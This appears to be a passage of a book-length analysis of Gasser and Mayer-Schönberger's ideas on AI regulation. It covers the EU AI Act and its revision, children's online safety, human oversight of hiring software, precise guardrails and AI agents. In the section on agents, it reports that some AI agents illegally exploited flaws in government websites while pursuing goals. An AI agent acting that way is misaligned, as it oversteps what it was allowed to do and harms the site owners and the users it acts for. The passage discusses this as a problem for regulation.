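After the European Union's AI Act came into force on August 1, 2024, audiences could ask Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger about an actual law. On November 9, Gasser joined a panel on AI governance at the Falling Walls Science Summit in Berlin. According to the programme entry, Falling Walls' *AI Governance* (2024), the panel would discuss whether the Act limits risk without holding back research. The Technical University of Munich's *Discussion on AI regulation* listed Gasser among the speakers on that question.

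TUM Campus Heilbronn's *AI Governance* paraphrases the panelists and reports no overall judgment of the Act from Gasser. He contrasted Europe's "hard law approach" with softer frameworks in countries such as Singapore and Brazil, and wanted jurisdictions to learn from one another. He also complained that current governance strategies lack clear societal goals. That is a problem for his own approach, because nobody can learn whether a rule has worked without knowing its purpose. The book's principles concern how a society should guide decisions, and they leave the goals to public deliberation.

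Amélie Heldt of the German Chancellery agreed with Gasser that rules must allow for learning, but she wanted them to last and expected courts to develop their meaning case by case without changes to the text. This is slower than amending the law, but it gives lobbyists fewer chances to renegotiate the whole law.

Just after Donald Trump won a second term, Gasser expected competition with China to dominate American AI policy and regulation to be used to strengthen the US position. He has been partly right. In early 2026 he and Mayer-Schönberger could point to an executive order in which Trump sought to override state AI laws in the name of national competitiveness.

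### Revising a law that has not fully applied

In the fall of 2025 the European Commission announced that it would revise the AI Act, parts of which had not yet taken effect. Commentators saw American pressure behind the decision, and groups such as European Digital Rights and Access Now warned that Europeans could lose hard-won protections. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger responded in a February 2026 essay for The Regulatory Review that they were uneasy about how certain both sides were, since nobody yet knows how AI will affect human decisions in the long run. In the early days of steam trains, they write, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the exploding boilers.

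They don't conclude that governments should wait. Waiting is also a decision, and they compare it to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. They think it is a mistake to believe that a society gets only one chance to regulate AI. People can change the regulations they make, so revising a law after learning more is "a crucial feature" of regulating a changing field. They want regulators to gather evidence for as long as a rule is in force and to keep improving how they learn. They admit this is difficult, because consensus is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability to revision.

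This is a good defense of revising rules in general, but it fits the Commission's revision badly. Regulators learn from a rule by watching it work, and the Commission wanted to change a law that was not yet fully in operation. If the commentators were right about American pressure, the Commission wanted the change because a powerful government disliked the law. Rules that are easy to correct are also easy to weaken, and because Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger explicitly put the politics aside, they offer no test for telling the two apart. One possible test would be to require evidence of how a rule works in practice before anyone loosens it, although that would also delay fixing obvious mistakes.

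Mayer-Schönberger was more critical of the Act itself when he spoke alone in Zurich on March 27, 2026. According to *Regulating AI* (2026), a conference report from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), he thought a single set of rules could not strengthen the internal market, promote innovation, fight discrimination and safeguard fundamental rights all at once. He called for modesty, saying that complete freedom from bias is an illusion and that regulation should therefore concentrate on the biases that do the most harm.

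He also said that transparency rarely solves complex regulatory problems, though two years earlier he had called it a precondition for some of the book's principles. Both can be true, since people need to see an error before they can correct it, but seeing it doesn't give them the power to correct it.

His other demand was that regulation protect the human ability to imagine options that appear in no training data. He gave the example of Peter Habeler and Reinhold Messner, who climbed Everest in 1978 without bottled oxygen. Every earlier party to reach the top had used it, so a model trained on those climbs would probably have recommended it. But game-playing programs that learn by trial and error have also found strong moves that no person had taught them.

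### Gasser on children's safety

Gasser's most detailed remarks from this period concern children. In the Technical University of Munich's *Report on digital safety for children and youths* (2026), an interview published on April 7, he and his colleague Sandra Cortesi explained why their working group opposes blanket bans on social media for young people. US courts had just ordered Meta and Google to pay substantial fines for failing to protect young people. Gasser thought the rulings could be a turning point because the courts had looked at how companies build their platforms and whether the companies had dealt with foreseeable risks.

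He called legal requirements "indispensable" but said policymakers should do more than draw red lines. They should make companies design products suitable for children, which in the American cases would mean leaving out addictive features and protecting children from abusive adults. The aim is for young people to learn to use media autonomously. He also wanted them to be able to report harmful content anonymously and get immediate help, ideally from trained peers.

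This extends his earlier support for bans. A strict rule on a company can give users more freedom, since a teenager whose app has no addictive features finds it easier to decide when to stop. Gasser's red lines conflict less with his preference for individual choice when they restrict the designer rather than the user.

Cortesi described how AI software on a phone might detect that a teenager has been looking at many posts about weight loss and suggest three with a different perspective. It might also display "Are you sure" before the teenager takes a revealing selfie. These are guardrails in the book's sense, because the teenager still decides. Cortesi wanted the analysis to stay on the device and thought that older teenagers might turn it off for a few months. Apple funded the project, and a phone maker could sell this kind of protection, so there is reason to look for independent evidence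 that it works better than a ban.

### The Ottawa conversation

The University of Ottawa announced a conversation with both authors, "Guardrails: Design Principles for Regulating AI", for November 2, 2026. No recording or report of it has been found, so whether it took place is uncertain. The announcement lists Mayer-Schönberger as professor of competitive governance at TUM, which makes him Gasser's colleague.

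In 2024 the Berkman Klein Center advertised "four design principles for decision governance". The Ottawa announcement instead described principles for AI regulation that are "actionable yet durable". This looks like a change of emphasis rather than of view, because the newer text still begins with how people make decisions and what part AI plays in them, and Gasser was already writing about rules for AI in 2024. But regulation mostly addresses the organizations that build, sell or use AI, so the narrower subject leaves less room for the customs and habits that the book also counts as guardrails.

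"Durable" seems to conflict with Mayer-Schönberger's statement in Zurich that regulation should be treated as provisional. The two are compatible if the principles last while the rules made under them change, as a constitution outlasts ordinary laws. It is more doubtful that the principles are "actionable." A lawmaker who accepts that a rule should encourage learning still has to decide how often to review it, who must supply the evidence, and what result would be bad enough to justify repealing it.

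### What human oversight would have to achieve

Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, is the provision closest to the book's subject. SATW reports that a proposal to delay the Act's rules for high-risk systems by a few months won approval on March 26, 2026, as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. Whatever the article's final wording and date, the book's principles suggest asking whether the person overseeing the system can refuse its advice, whether errors become visible, and whether anyone can undo the decision.

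Suppose a company receives 400 applications for a job and its software recommends 20. A recruiter oversees the result and is formally free to choose someone else, but doing so means looking at the other 380 applications, which would take almost 32 hours at five minutes each. The company bought the software to save that time. The right to refuse is of little use unless the employer allows time for it and doesn't treat every disagreement with the software as a mistake.

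Errors are harder to see because rejected applicants, like refused borrowers, never get to show how they would have performed. A recruiter can't learn this by paying closer attention. Interviewing a few low-ranked applicants at random might help, but a law requiring it would impose a duty to experiment, which goes beyond a duty to oversee.

Until someone signs a contract, the recruiter can undo the decision by reopening the list. After that, another person has the job, and a wrongly rejected applicant can hope for compensation or a fairer hearing next time. Oversight happens before the harm, so the applicant needs a separate right to complain afterwards.

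Human oversight therefore helps mainly with refusing advice, and the experiments on people and AI suggest that even refusing advice can make results worse where the machine is more accurate than the person. A legislator who wants accurate hiring should test whether the recruiter's changes improve it. If the aim is to give applicants someone to persuade, oversight is worth some loss of accuracy, but only if applicants can reach the recruiter.

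### Precise limits on each use

In *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* (2026), Vasant Dhar and João Sedoc of New York University call for much more exact guardrails. They built a system called DBOT that imitates their colleague Aswath Damodaran, an expert on valuing companies. Damodaran gives the same answer when asked to value a company several times in a day or two without new information. DBOT's answers vary, and Dhar and Sedoc could not eliminate the variation. About two-thirds of its valuations lie within roughly 7 percent of the average. They say they would trust the system much less if that range were 30 percent.

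They conclude that governments can't regulate AI itself and should regulate its uses, by specifying how much variation is acceptable in each and where the boundaries lie. A financial product might have to disclose how much its answers vary. An AI companion might need age verification, limits on the relationship, and a way to detect users at risk. Their model is finance, where banks created compliance departments when new laws followed the scandals of the 1990s. They say that AI companies have no such departments because there are no regulations to comply with, but this overlooks the AI Act.

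Dhar and Sedoc don't discuss Gasser's work, but they share his view that the answer is not in the technology. Their disclosure rule would also fit his principles. An investor who knows that a valuation may shift by 7 percent can decide how much to rely on it, just as a shopper can use a nutrition label to decide what to buy.

A fixed ceiling on variation, by contrast, would be a thin rule in Daston's sense, which an inspector could check easily but which might soon be out of date. Dhar and Sedoc's own evidence supports this, since they found that OpenAI's latest model, which was supposed to flatter users less, was also gloomier about financial markets. A regulator would have to revisit the limits with each new model, and would need the revision procedures that Gasser recommends.

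A system with low variation can also be wrong. A lending model that estimates the same applicant's risk of default at 8 percent every time is consistent, even if the true risk is 2 percent. Precise limits are useful only where regulators know what to measure.

### Agents that act without a decision at each step

Dhar and Sedoc begin with a case that is also difficult for Gasser. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that some of its AI agents had illegally exploited flaws in government websites. An agent is a system that pursues a goal for its user and carries out the steps itself. Esade's *Who's really in charge?* (2026) describes this as AI shifting from a tool to a decision-maker. United Nations University distinguishes a chatbot, which can be wrong, from an agent, which can do something wrong.

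If an agent breaks into a website while pursuing a harmless goal, there may be no human decision at that step for a guardrail to guide. Asking the user to approve every step would restore human decisions only as a formality. If the agent took 200 steps an hour, the user would have 18 seconds to consider each one and would soon just be pressing a button, as Mayer-Schönberger feared.

The principles could instead apply to the decision to delegate. A user might set the goal, a spending limit and a list of forbidden actions, and require the agent to stop before any step it can't reverse. An agent booking a trip could compare fares and hold a seat on its own but would have to ask before buying a nonrefundable ticket. A record of its steps would let the user learn from a bad result and set tighter limits next time.

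This preserves much of what Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger want, as long as the agent stays within the limits. Ensuring that it does requires technical guardrails, which their book leaves aside. The more steps people delegate, the more their approach depends on those technical guardrails. No public statement by Gasser about AI agents has been found, so it is not known whether he would extend the principles in this way or restrict the delegation itself.

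### Harm that cannot be reversed

Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger's reply to the "one shot" view also has a limit, because Parliament can repeal a bad rule but can't undo the harm people suffered while it was in force. In their steam engine example, engineers and governments could learn from exploding boilers because each explosion was local and there were always more trains. Those lessons couldn't help the passengers who had already died, and a harm that struck a whole society at once might leave nobody able to apply what was learned.

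Gasser has not answered this objection directly, but his interviews contain parts of an answer. He told TUM that some uses of AI need bans, and also that people still have to understand the social effects of an "incredible surge in innovation." In the 2026 interview he stressed that companies should deal with foreseeable risks when they design a product. Together, these statements suggest strict rules in advance where a harm is both foreseeable and permanent, and tentative rules where people can recover from a mistake. Cortesi's selfie warning applies the same idea on a small scale, because it comes before there is a picture to share.

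Tentative rules do not prevent permanent harms that nobody foresees, but banning everything that might conceivably cause such harm would stop the experiments Gasser wants regulators to learn from. Releasing a system to a small group first would reduce the damage from some of these harms, but only those that appear quickly and stay within the group.
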